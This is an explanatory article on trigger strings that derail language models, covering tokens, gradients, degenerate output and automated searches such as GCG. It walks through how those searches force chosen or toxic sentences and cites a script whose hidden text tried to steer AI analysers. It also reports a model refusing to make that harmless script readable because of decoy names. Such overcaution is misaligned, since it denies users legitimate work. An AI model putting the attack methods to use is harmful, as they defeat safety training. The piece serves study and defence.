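# Strings that derail language models, and training models to resist them

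## How a language model reads text, and what an adversarial input is

A trigger string is a short sequence of words or symbols that reliably changes a language model's output in an unwanted way when it appears in the input. The model may produce gibberish, repeat itself endlessly, answer a question nobody asked, or emit text that an attacker chose in advance. Some of these strings arise by accident from how developers built the model. Researchers have found others by automated search, and people can also plant them by tampering with the training data. Developers can train a model to respond normally to a known string, but researchers disagree about how much this training reduces the model's ordinary abilities.

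Understanding these strings and the training against them requires knowing how a language model turns text into numbers and back, and knowing about an older discovery in image recognition.

### Tokens, vectors and attention

A large language model is a neural network, which is a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. It takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece. *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), gives the example "so long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of .44 and "the" has .33.

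A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build that vocabulary by byte-pair encoding (BPE). They start from single characters, merge the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new entry, and repeat until the vocabulary reaches the size they want. Common English words therefore tend to get their own entry, while rarer words and words in other languages are split into several tokens. For example, the German title of one of Einstein's papers has 12 words and takes 27 tokens. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) lists vocabularies of 128,000 entries for DeepSeek 3.2, 151,643 for Qwen 3 and 262,144 for Gemma 3.

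Every entry has an arbitrary index number, such as 326 for "and" in the textbook's example. The model uses this number only to look up the token's embedding, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers adjusted during training. This list is a vector, which represents a point in a space with that many dimensions. Tokens that occur in similar surroundings end up near each other, so "sweet" is closer to "honey" than to "fried". The rest of the network works only on these vectors and has no direct access to the spelling.

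The network has many layers between the embeddings and the prediction, and each normally contains attention, the step that moves information from one position in the text to another. For each token, the network computes three more vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens it may draw on, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values. In a toy example from the slides of the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture, "sat" in "The cat sat on the mat" gives a weight of .40 to "cat", .35 to "mat" and .05 to the first "The". This example uses tokens in both directions, whereas the left-to-right models behind chat assistants draw only on earlier tokens. A layer runs several of these "attention heads" in parallel. Jurafsky and Martin show one that links an object to its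 verb and another that links "her" back to "she". A string in the prompt can affect the whole answer because every later token can draw on it through attention.

### From probabilities to an answer

At the last position, the network produces a score for each entry in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to each score and dividing each result by their sum. In Jurafsky and Martin's example with a four-word vocabulary, scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08.

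A program then picks one token. It can always take the most probable one, which produces generic and repetitive text, or it can draw at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is by dividing the scores before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to .59, at 0.1 it rises to .95, and at 10 the four words are almost equally probable. The program adds the chosen token to the input, runs the network again, and stops when the model generates a special token that marks the end of the response. Nothing in this loop checks whether the answer makes sense. If the end token never becomes probable enough, the text continues until it reaches an outside limit, and any strange token the model generates becomes part of the input for the next one.

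The same probabilities can be used to calculate perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually occurred (the *n*th root of the product of the *n* probabilities). In the textbook's example, "all" had a probability of .44, and "the" after it had .77. The product is about .34, its square root about .58, and the perplexity about 1.7, so the model was roughly as uncertain as someone choosing between fewer than two equally likely options. If the two tokens were instead unrelated fragments to which the model gave a probability of 1 in 10,000 each, the perplexity would be 10,000.

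### What training adds

In pretraining, developers run the network over trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. At each position they compute a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token. A probability of .44 costs 0.82 and a probability of .08 costs 2.5. They then adjust the weights so that the average loss falls. (Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of that average.)

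A model at this stage continues text, which may not be what a user wants. When someone told an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced another instruction, "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." Developers address this with instruction tuning. They continue training the model on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with good responses, and compute the loss only on the responses. Some pairs teach refusal. One example in Jurafsky and Martin pairs a question about how to obtain someone's social security number with a refusal that includes the reason. A further stage, preference alignment, uses two responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more probable and the other less probable. Developers also train many recent models with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

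A refusal is a run of tokens that training has made probable after certain requests, and other text in the input can shift those probabilities again. None of these stages puts a separate filter in front of the model. Sameer Singh, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, said of tuning in Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?* that "you're just changing the way it expresses things". Tuning does change the weights, but Singh's point is that what the model absorbed in pretraining is largely still there.

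### Gradients

Developers use a gradient to work out which way to adjust each of a model's billions of weights. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number that could change. Each slope is how fast some output rises or falls when that number increases slightly.

In the four-word vocabulary, raising the score of "all" from 1.2 to 1.3 increases its probability from .44 to about .47, so the slope is positive. Raising the score of "the" by the same amount instead lowers the probability of "all" to about .43, so that slope is negative. In a real network the chain from a number to the output is far longer, but a procedure called backpropagation computes all the slopes in a single backward pass.

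Trainers and attackers both use gradients. A trainer holds the text fixed and adjusts the weights to make the right next token more probable, while an attacker holds the weights fixed and changes the input to make a chosen output more probable. Adversarial training alternates between the two, making inputs that fool the model and then training on them. In both cases, the gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the current weights or input, so small steps are fairly safe, but the results of large ones may differ from what the gradient indicates.

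### The panda

An image can be changed by very small amounts. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered photographs that a network had classified correctly. The changes were hardly visible to a person, but the network then labelled every altered photograph shown in the paper an ostrich. Szegedy and colleagues called such inputs adversarial examples, meaning inputs that someone has deliberately changed, usually very slightly, so that a model gets them wrong. The US standards institute NIST (2025) credits Biggio and colleagues with finding a similar method independently in the same year, and traces related attacks on spam filters to 2004.

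The best-known case is a photograph of a panda in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The network classified the original as "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a small change to the photograph's colour values, it answered "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the caption of a reprint in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiology. The two pictures look the same to a person. No colour value changed by more than .007 on the network's scale, which corresponds to the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image file can store.

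The recipe takes one line:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here *x* is the image, *y* its correct label, θ the network's weights, and *J* the loss, a number that grows as the network gets the label more wrong. ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the image, which gives the slope of the loss for each colour value. The attacker uses only the sign of each slope, which shows whether raising the value would raise the loss, and moves the value by the tiny amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. η is the resulting pattern of changes to add to the image.

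Goodfellow and colleagues explain that such small changes can be enough because they add up across many inputs. Suppose part of the network multiplies each of *n* input values by a weight and adds up the products, and the weights have an average size of *m*. If every input changes by ε in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by ε·*m*·*n*. With 150,000 colour values, weights of about 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, the sum rises by 10.5, which is far larger than scores like 1.2 and 0.9. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically move the sum by about 0.03.

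Szegedy and colleagues had already found a gap between the effects of random and adversarial changes in an experiment on handwritten digits. The classifier was right 51% of the time when random noise made the digits hardly readable, but 0% of the time after adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large. So we learn very little about this weakness from ordinary testing with noisy inputs.

The counting argument is exact only for a linear sum like the one above. Deep networks are not linear, and Szegedy and colleagues had pictured adversarial examples as rare pockets that random sampling almost never hits. Goodfellow and colleagues replied that networks are linear enough in practice, and cited the success of a one-step method built on this assumption as evidence. This is decent evidence, but it hardly rules out other causes. Research on the question has continued for over a decade, including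 *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

### Why text is different

Text is discrete, so it can't change gradually the way a blue pixel can become slightly redder. Each position holds one token or another, and there is no token partway between "pancake" and "rutabaga", to use an example from Science News. Trying every possible string is also impractical, because 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 can form about 10¹⁰² different strings.

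Embeddings let an attacker use the gradient, within limits, because the model computes with vectors, which can change smoothly. The attacker can calculate which direction in embedding space would make a chosen output more probable. But almost no point in that space corresponds to a token, so a step in the best direction ends at a point that nobody can type. The attacker has to jump to a real token instead, which is a large step, and the gradient is unreliable over large steps. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a widely used search method, therefore uses the gradient only to suggest promising token swaps and tests them by running the model. An attacker who controls the model's internals can also skip the tokens and change the vectors directly.

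Text also has no obvious equivalent of a change "too small to see". Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and then the model should answer differently. An adversarial string is usually visible, but it counts as adversarial because no reader would see it as a reason for the change in output. Gibberish strings also have unusually high perplexity, which Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland and colleagues used to detect them in 2023. Science News reports that within two months another team had produced readable strings that pass a perplexity filter.

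### What the attacker has access to

Computing a gradient requires the model's weights. Developers of open-weight models publish them for anyone to download, while users of a closed model can only send prompts and read the responses. Security researchers distinguish white-box attacks, which use knowledge of a system's internals, from black-box attacks, which don't. NIST reserves "white-box" for attackers with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and would call an attacker who has the weights but not the data "gray-box". Language model researchers commonly call that case white-box too, because the weights are enough to compute the gradient.

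A black-box attacker can still find adversarial inputs. If the system returns probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the input and observing how the probabilities change. If it returns only a final answer, the attacker has less information to guide the search, but recent methods typically succeed against image classifiers with fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also build a white-box attack on a different model and try the result on the target. Hiding the gradient therefore provides little protection. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes a classifier that outputs only "airplane", without percentages. The attacker can no longer use the percentages to guide the search, but every image that fooled the classifier before still fools it, and the attacker can often find such images using a substitute model with a usable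 gradient.

### Two numbers to read together

Researchers report an attack's effectiveness as its attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wants. An attack on a digit classifier clearly succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong label. With a language model, researchers have to choose what counts as success, so two papers that use different criteria can report very different rates for the same string.

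Utility, reported alongside the attack success rate, is how well the model does ordinary, harmless tasks. Researchers usually measure it as accuracy on benchmarks such as MMLU, a set of 15,908 exam-style questions in 57 subjects. The success rate isn't enough on its own because a model that refuses every request will never output the attacker's text, but it will be useless.

Goodfellow and colleagues measured error rates on both altered and unaltered images of handwritten digits. Their one-step attack fooled an ordinarily trained network on 89.4% of the altered images. Adversarial training reduced that to 17.9%, although the network still assigned high confidence to its remaining mistakes. In the same experiments, the error rate on unaltered digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, so robustness did not reduce accuracy on this small task. But NIST, reviewing a decade of later work, describes "an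 inherent trade-off between robustness and accuracy".

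## What counts as degenerate output

Degenerate output is text that does not work as an answer to the request. If someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and it replies "Sydney", the reply is wrong but not degenerate, because it addresses the question and a reader can check it. A thousand repetitions of "the city is" would be degenerate, and so would a paragraph about growing tomatoes, because neither gives any answer.

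Degenerate output takes five main forms. Random gibberish has no sentence structure or meaning. In a repetition loop, the model produces the same word, line or passage over and over. Off-topic text is fluent but unrelated to the prompt. Endless text runs on because the model never produces the end token. It often loops, but it can also ramble without repeating itself. In a blanket refusal, the model declines whatever the user asks. A refusal that responds to something in the request is not degenerate, even when it is too cautious. Telling the two kinds of refusal apart requires changing the request and checking whether the model still refuses.

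A coherent answer to a harmful request is a different failure from degenerate output, because the text works as an answer and is dangerous for that reason. The fix also differs, since a developer wants the model to answer normally after a string that causes gibberish but to refuse after a string that unlocks harmful answers.

The same search methods can produce either compliance or degenerate text, since a search only needs a number to raise or lower. Raising the probability that the response opens with agreement tends to produce compliance, while lowering the probability of the end token produces endless text. A search for compliance can also produce degenerate text. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, trained small models to respond the same way however the prompt is split into tokens, and then attacked them. One attack,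 BEAST, searches for a 40-token suffix that makes the model comply with a harmful request. Against one retrained version of Google's gemma-3-4b, it led to harmful answers in about 25% of cases and degenerate text in 41%. The attack may not have caused all of the degenerate text, because that version also gave degenerate responses to 29% of harmless test questions without an attack.

### Perplexity and repetition

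Perplexity separates some degenerate text from ordinary writing. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, generate 5,000 passages by continuing the openings of web documents. They compared several ways of picking the next token by computing the passages' perplexity under the same model and counting how many ended in a loop, meaning a phrase that appeared at least three times in a row.

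| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Most probable token every time | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, which tracks 16 candidate continuations and keeps the most probable | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Random draw from the whole vocabulary | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Random draw from the top 95% of the probability | 13.13 | 0.36% |

A perplexity filter therefore needs both a ceiling, which can catch gibberish, and a floor to catch loops, which score far below human text. Holtzman and colleagues set no cut-off and argue only that good text should score close to human text. A floor can wrongly flag short passages, because a stock phrase such as "so long and thanks for all the" is also very predictable. If a trigger string in the prompt has made gibberish probable, that gibberish will have a low perplexity under the attacked model, so it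 makes more sense to score the output with a second model or with the string removed.

Wolf and colleagues use a rule that needs no model. They call a response degenerate if it meets any one of three conditions:

- it has fewer than three words;
- fewer than 20% of its words are distinct;
- it is long and compresses to less than a fifth of its length.

Compression detects repetition because a compression program stores a repeated passage once and then refers back to it. "The pancake is ready" repeated 50 times fails because only 4 of its 200 words, or 2%, are distinct. Random gibberish passes because its words are mostly different and it hardly compresses. "Paris" fails as a reply to a question about the capital of France. The 20% threshold also suits only fairly short responses, like those in these experiments, which were at most 256 tokens long, because common words recur and the share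 of distinct words falls as a text gets longer.

Neither perplexity nor the three-part rule catches refusals or fluent text on the wrong subject. Wolf and colleagues detect refusals by searching the first 200 characters for set phrases. When they added spelling errors to the prompts, this method missed 7% to 30.5% of refusals, depending on the model.

### When a judge mistakes rubbish for harm

Researchers who measure attack success on thousands of responses usually have another model judge them. Wolf and colleagues used Llama-Guard-3-8B, which labels responses as safe or unsafe. It labeled 73% of the degenerate responses and 16% of the others as unsafe, although the degenerate ones contained nothing harmful.

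Counting degenerate output as a success can produce a high attack success rate even when a model gives almost no unsafe responses. One retrained version of Llama-3.2-3B appeared to give unsafe responses to 19% of harmful requests with no attack. About 24% of its responses were degenerate, and the rate fell to 0.5% once Wolf and colleagues stopped counting those as successes. For the gemma model under the BEAST attack, the rate fell from 64% to 24.5%.

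At a 73% error rate, every ten percentage points of degenerate text add about seven points to the measured success rate. Published rates are therefore probably too high when an attack or a defence often breaks the model and nobody filtered the responses first. The correction is small for models that stay coherent. It changed few of Wolf and colleagues' results, and most of those came from a single training method. They tested one judge on three models of at most 7 billion parameters, and other judges may make this mistake more or less often.

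Excluding degenerate text from the count makes a model that produces rubbish look safe. The gemma version above scores much better after this correction, but its training also cut its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 54 percentage points from 74.5%. The share of degenerate responses therefore needs its own column beside attack success and utility.

Degenerate text also accounts for only part of the judge's error. In a hand check of 56 responses that Llama-Guard had called unsafe, 39 were harmful compliance, 9 were off-topic, 7 were refusals and 1 was degenerate. One annotator did the check, using responses generated before Wolf and colleagues fixed a fault in their test set-up. A second judge, the HarmBench classifier, gave lower attack success rates throughout. For one model, the rate was 13%, compared with 32.5% from Llama-Guard.

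### Why models loop without an attacker

Loops are common in normal use, so a loop after a strange string is weak evidence that the string caused it. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 the opening of a story about English-speaking unicorns, and with beam search the model soon began repeating the name of a Mexican university. They found that each repetition of a phrase makes another repetition more likely, and this held for most phrases they tried, including randomly sampled ones.

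People rarely choose the most predictable next word many times in a row. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this is because speakers avoid stating the obvious, so a program that always picks the most probable token drifts away from human text and towards repetition. Drawing from the whole vocabulary can derail the text, because tens of thousands of tokens each have a tiny probability but together come up often. In one sample about stranded whales, GPT-2 invented a creature called the "umidauda".

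Cundy and Ermon (2023), in *SequenceMatch*, explain why one bad token can lead to many more. A model is trained on text written by people, but when it generates text, it continues its own output. If each token has a probability ε of making the text unlike the training data, the probability that this hasn't happened after *n* tokens is (1 − ε)ⁿ, or about 37% after 1,000 tokens when ε is 0.001. Once it happens, training barely constrains what the model does next, and there may be no sensible way to continue. A trigger string could plausibly have the same effect in one step by making the input itself unfamiliar.

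Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, or top-p, to fix both problems. The program keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, often 0.9 or 0.95, and draws only from those. The table shows how well it avoids starting a loop. But Chen and Wang (2026) found in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* that once a loop has started, top-p can make it impossible to escape. Suppose *p* is 0.9 and the token that continues the loop has a probability of 0.93. That token alone reaches the threshold, so the program discards all the others, including the end token, and the chance of continuing the loop rises from 93% to 100%.

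The chance that a loop survives *m* more copies is a product,

P(at least *m* more copies) = Q₁ × Q₂ × … × Qₘ

where each Q is the chance of completing one more copy. If every Q is 0.99, the loop has about a 37% chance of lasting another 100 copies. If every Q is exactly 1, it never ends. Chen and Wang repeated sentences and other short texts up to 200 times in the input of eleven open models and read off the probabilities. With *p* at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the texts had locked in this way by the last ten repetitions. With a draw from the whole vocabulary, none had.

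Many programs subtract a penalty from the score of any token that has already appeared. A fixed penalty of 2 only raises the locking point from a probability of 0.9 to 0.985, which a strong loop still exceeds. Chen and Wang prove that a penalty guarantees escape if it keeps growing until it outweighs the model's preference for the loop over unused tokens. DRY, a popular penalty that grows with the length of the repeated passage, restarts its count at line breaks, colons and quotation marks to protect formatting. Loops are most frequent in lists and data files, which are full of these characters. Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of its responses to structured prompts and in none of its responses to prose prompts. When Chen and Wang added a penalty for the number of repetitions, the number of loops that ran to the length limit fell from 150 in 1,800 responses to none.

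Loops have become a practical problem again with models that write out long reasoning before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open models problems from a mathematics contest and counted a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of responses, while its teacher, the larger model whose outputs it was trained on, looped in 4%. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the extra looping to errors in learning.

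They describe one way this can happen. Suppose the teacher takes the right next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. If the student can't distinguish the right step from four others, training spreads the 70% over all five, which leaves 14% each. Restating the fact still has 30%, so it is now the most probable choice, after which the student faces the same choice again. Harder problems should then cause more loops, and they did. The same small model looped 51% of the time on harder problems and 13% on easier ones. A higher temperature breaks most loops, but the responses stay longer than the teacher's because the student still hasn't learned the right step.

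Several parts of the network seem to contribute to repetition. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that middle layers detect repeated patterns and later layers amplify the copying. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports that reasoning models concentrate their attention on the first tokens and the most recent ones. Once the recent text is all repetition, the model draws mainly on that text and becomes more confident in repeating it. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) reviews work reporting that models, especially smaller ones, also fall back on repetition when they are uncertain what comes next.

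Researchers still disagree about what originally causes looping. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, point to the training data, because they found a strong correlation between repetition in the data and in the output, and looping dropped sharply when they stopped models from attending to repeated words during training. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared finished models. He started each one from 96 random pairs of tokens, showed it only the last two tokens at every step, and always took the most probable next one. Pythia-160M ended up repeating a single token from 43% of the starts and GPT-Neo-125M from 5%, although the models are about the same size and were trained on the same collection of text. Data and size alone therefore can't explain this behaviour. But the set-up is far from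 normal use, and a comparison of finished models can't refute an experiment that changed the training, so both accounts may be partly right.

### Attacks on length

An attacker can aim for long output to run up the operator's costs or slow the service for other users. In 2021, Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples, inputs tuned by search to make a network use as much energy and time as possible. *Engorgio* (2025) uses gradients to find prompts that keep the end token improbable. *LoopGuard* (2026) cites work by Hammouri and colleagues on "non-halting" prompts, which reliably drove models into sustained repetition under controlled conditions.

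In OverThink (2025), the attacker hides decoy puzzles in documents that a reasoning model will read, and the model generates many tokens working on them before it answers the user. This raises the cost of running the model, but the answer can still be correct, so the output is not degenerate by the definition above.

### Hard cases

When a user asks for filler text for a page layout, or for the word "pancake" 200 times, output that does what they asked is a good answer even though it would fail a perplexity threshold or the three-part rule. A well-written news article in reply to the pancake request would be degenerate, even though it would pass every automatic check. Models do sometimes break off into unrelated text like this after long repetition. Gibberish that follows a planted trigger is also degenerate, even though an attacker intended it.

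Refusals are harder to classify. *Why Is This Fingerprinting Script Creating Bioweapons?* (veritas, 2026) describes a script found while crawling 10,000 websites for code that identifies visitors' browsers. Some of its functions had names about lethal doses of poison. It also contained invisible characters that decoded to a fake instruction demanding guides to weapons and cyberattacks, along with references to the Tiananmen Square protests. veritas asked OpenAI's Astra to make the code readable and explained that the names were probably there to mislead AI models. Astra refused, citing biological safety, and refused again under a setting called Daybreak Blue. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 complied with the same request.

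We have only veritas's inference that the script's developers meant to block AI analysis, but it is hard to think of another use for the invisible text. The file was worth analysing because it also appeared to contain malicious code that would run outside a browser. Some caution was reasonable, since a person with bad intentions could also say that the alarming names are decoys. But making a browser script readable doesn't give anyone a weapon, so Astra refused because of words that were irrelevant to the task. We would need to test other requests about the same file to tell whether this was a blanket refusal. If Astra also declined to count the lines, the names would be working as a trigger string.

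## Finding a trigger string by search

Anyone who can read a model's probabilities can look for a trigger string automatically. They choose an output, start from a meaningless string of fixed length, and keep changing its tokens to make that output more probable. They don't need to know why a string works, and the resulting strings usually look like gibberish.

### The quantity to minimise

Let *V* be the vocabulary, *x* a string of *n* tokens from it, and *y* = (*y*₁, …, *y*ₘ) the target output. The search looks for the string that minimises

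F(x) = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)]

This is the pretraining loss summed over the target, but the attacker changes the input and keeps the weights fixed. If the target is "Pancakes are ready" and its three tokens have probabilities of .01, .5 and .8, the loss is 4.61 + 0.69 + 0.22 = 5.52. A loss of zero means the model is certain to produce the target. To attach the string to a user's request, the attacker includes the request in the input and changes only the string.

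The attacker knows the target in advance, so a program can append it to the input and read all *m* probabilities from a single run of the model. Each test therefore takes little compute, which matters because a search needs thousands of them.

Attackers usually target only the first few words of a response. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that a model that begins with harmful text tends to continue it. In one of their tests, however, the chat model Vicuna swore at the user as intended, then said it was kidding and asked how it could help.

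### From single letters to whole strings

The difficulty is choosing which token to change. A network receives each token as a list of zeros with a single 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary. The gradient therefore contains a slope for every entry in the vocabulary at every position, including all the tokens that aren't there. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used this to estimate the effect of replacing token *a* with token *b*:

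change in loss ≈ (slope for b) − (slope for a)

One forward run and one backward pass therefore estimate the effect of every possible swap, whereas testing the swaps directly would take one run each. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier that read news articles letter by letter and sorted them into four topics. Changing one letter of the word "mood" made the classifier relabel an article from "World" to "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence. The attack succeeded on 98% of articles, while human readers' median accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

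He and Glass (2018), in *Detecting Egregious Responses in Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, asked whether a chat model trained on friendly technical support could be made to insult its user. They called an input that did this a "trigger input" and, unlike Ebrahimi and colleagues, didn't require it to resemble a real message.

They first tried treating the input as continuous numbers, as one would with an image. This found inputs that produced 63% of a list of ordinary replies, but when they rounded each position to a real word, none of the inputs still worked. They then searched using only real words. Their program took one position at a time, used the gradient to shortlist 100 words, tested each by running the model, and kept the best before moving to the next position. This found inputs that produced 65% to 83% of the ordinary replies, depending on the model. It never made an insult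 the support model's most probable reply, although many insults became about as probable, per word, as normal text.

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) wanted one string that would work on many inputs, so they minimised the average loss over a batch instead of the loss on a single input. They also tested strings of different lengths on a classifier of film reviews. It correctly classified about 86% of positive reviews with no added words, 46% with one, 29% with three and 13% with ten.

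### How GCG works

Greedy Coordinate Gradient comes from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It repeats five steps:

1. Run the model on the current string and compute the loss on the target.
2. Use the gradient to score every possible swap of one token, and shortlist the most promising replacements at each position.
3. Pick a random sample of swaps from the shortlists.
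4. Run the model on each sampled string to get its actual loss.
5. Keep the string with the lowest loss and start again.

Suppose the target is the single word "pancake" and the current string is "lamp ! seven river", after which "pancake" has a probability of .001 and the loss is 6.91. All the numbers here are invented. The program samples three swaps:

| Swap | Loss estimated from the gradient | Probability of "pancake" when tested | Actual loss |
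|---|---|---|---|
| "river" → "Tuesday" | 3.9 | .0004 | 7.82 |
| "!" → "syrup" | 4.4 | .010 | 4.61 |
| "lamp" → "batter" | 5.1 | .020 | 3.91 |

The gradient ranked "Tuesday" first, but swapping it in lowered the probability of "pancake", so step 4 is necessary. The program keeps "batter ! seven river" and computes a new gradient, because the effect of each swap depends on the other tokens. In the next round, "syrup" raises the probability to .15, and in the third, replacing "river" with an opening bracket raises it to .55. At .55, no other word can be more probable, so a program that always picks the most probable token will output "pancake". Unlike "batter" and "syrup", the tokens in real strings often have no visible connection to the target.

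Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) ran such a search on the model Falcon-7b in *What's the Magic Word?*. Falcon-7b has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so a ten-token string allows about 655,000 single-token swaps. The researchers shortlisted 128 replacements per position, tested 768 swaps per round and stopped after 34 rounds. This required about 26,000 runs of the model and took roughly two minutes on one graphics processor.

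GCG's closest predecessor, AutoPrompt (2020), also tests shortlisted swaps, but only at a single position chosen beforehand. GCG compares swaps across all positions, which made a large difference with the same number of model runs. When Zou and colleagues searched for inputs that would make Vicuna-7B output an exact harmful sentence, GCG succeeded in 88% of cases and AutoPrompt in 25%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rates were 57% and 3%.

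### Which words a short string can force

Bhargava and colleagues asked how much of a model's output someone can control with a few tokens. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for strings of up to ten tokens that, when placed before a passage, made a chosen token the most probable continuation. They call a token "reachable" if such a string exists within the length limit. They built strings of up to three tokens one token at a time, trying the whole vocabulary at each step, and used GCG for longer ones.

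Bhargava and colleagues found a string that made the model output the token that really came next in Wikipedia at least 97% of the time on all three models they tested. This is the least surprising result, since the model often already considers that token likely. Any of the model's 75 most probable tokens was reachable at least 85% of the time. They then drew targets evenly from the whole ranking, so most were tokens the model considered very improbable. They still reached 46% of these on Falcon-7b, some with strings of four tokens or fewer. Among the targets they reached, a token's original rank was almost unrelated to how long the string had to be.

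So a prompt can make a model produce a word even if that word is unlikely after ordinary text. But Bhargava and colleagues tested only single words, and forcing a sentence is much harder.

They also proved a limit for one attention layer. The output of attention is a weighted average, so the string has to compete with the fixed text for weight. The string's share of the weight is at most

k·c / (g + k·c)

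where *k* is the number of tokens in the string, *c* is the most that any one of them can count for, and *g* is the total for the fixed text. If *g* is 10 and *c* is 2, one token can take up to 17% of the weight and ten tokens up to 67%. If the fixed text pulls the output further from the target than a string with this share could correct, no string of that length will work.

This is an impossibility result, which is rare in this area. However, it covers only one layer in isolation, and it concerns vectors inside the model rather than the words a user sees. Bhargava and colleagues describe extending it to a full model as an open problem.

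### Gibberish that produces whole sentences

In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) searched for strings, which they called "LM Babel", that would make a chat model output a complete sentence chosen in advance. They ran GCG for 1,000 rounds to find each 20-token string, which served as the entire user message. The 800 target sentences came from Wikipedia, news headlines, company emails and a list of toxic sentences. An attempt succeeded only if the response contained the exact target.

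| Source of the target | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-13B | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic sentences | 55% | 42% | 81% | 77% |
| Wikipedia | 40% | 30% | 66% | 71% |
| Headlines | 29% | 13% | 40% | 44% |
| Emails | 20% | 13% | 35% | 35% |

The search succeeded much more often on short targets. For sentences of up to 10 tokens, the success rate was 91% on Vicuna-7B and 71% on LLaMA2-7B. For sentences of more than 22 tokens, it fell below 20% on Vicuna-7B and below 10% on LLaMA2-7B. Lengthening the trigger string from 20 to 30 tokens raised the rate for Wikipedia sentences on LLaMA2-7B from 40% to 67%. When the target was a random sequence of tokens, the success rate was under 3%.

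The result for toxic sentences is surprising because the developers had trained these models not to write them. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that this training doesn't carry over to inputs that look nothing like normal language. That explanation seems right but incomplete, because the toxic sentences were also among the most predictable targets, which makes them easier to force regardless of safety training. The results show that safety training gave little protection here, but not that toxic text is easier to force than equally predictable harmless text.

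Cherepanova and Zou compared their gibberish strings with the plain instruction "Repeat this sentence", followed by the target. On the LLaMA models, the gibberish worked better. For Wikipedia sentences on LLaMA2-7B, the typical target token had a probability of roughly .55 after the gibberish and .15 after the instruction. On Vicuna, the instruction usually worked better.

The strings have some structure. On average, about 2 of the 20 tokens also occurred in the target. Strings for Wikipedia sentences often contained fragments such as "wiki", which never appeared in the targets, and some strings for headlines contained "news" or "title". The search had apparently found tokens that make a certain kind of text more likely. Pairs of neighbouring tokens were also slightly more predictable than in random strings, though much less so than in English.

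Most of these strings stop working after a small change. Removing or replacing a single token broke more than 70% of them, and changing two or more broke over 90%. Removing the punctuation broke 97%. This is partly because a response with even one wrong word counts as a failure. The fragility also fits how GCG works, since it selects each token for its effect in combination with the others and its objective doesn't reward strings that survive editing.

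Another experiment used a version of LLaMA2-7B that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. GCG could still make it output sentences about Harry Potter in 36% of cases, compared with 66% for the original model. GCG had the target sentence from the start and adjusted the string until the model produced it, which could in principle work even if the model hadn't stored the fact. The result therefore doesn't show that the model still had the knowledge.

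### Searching with no prompt at all

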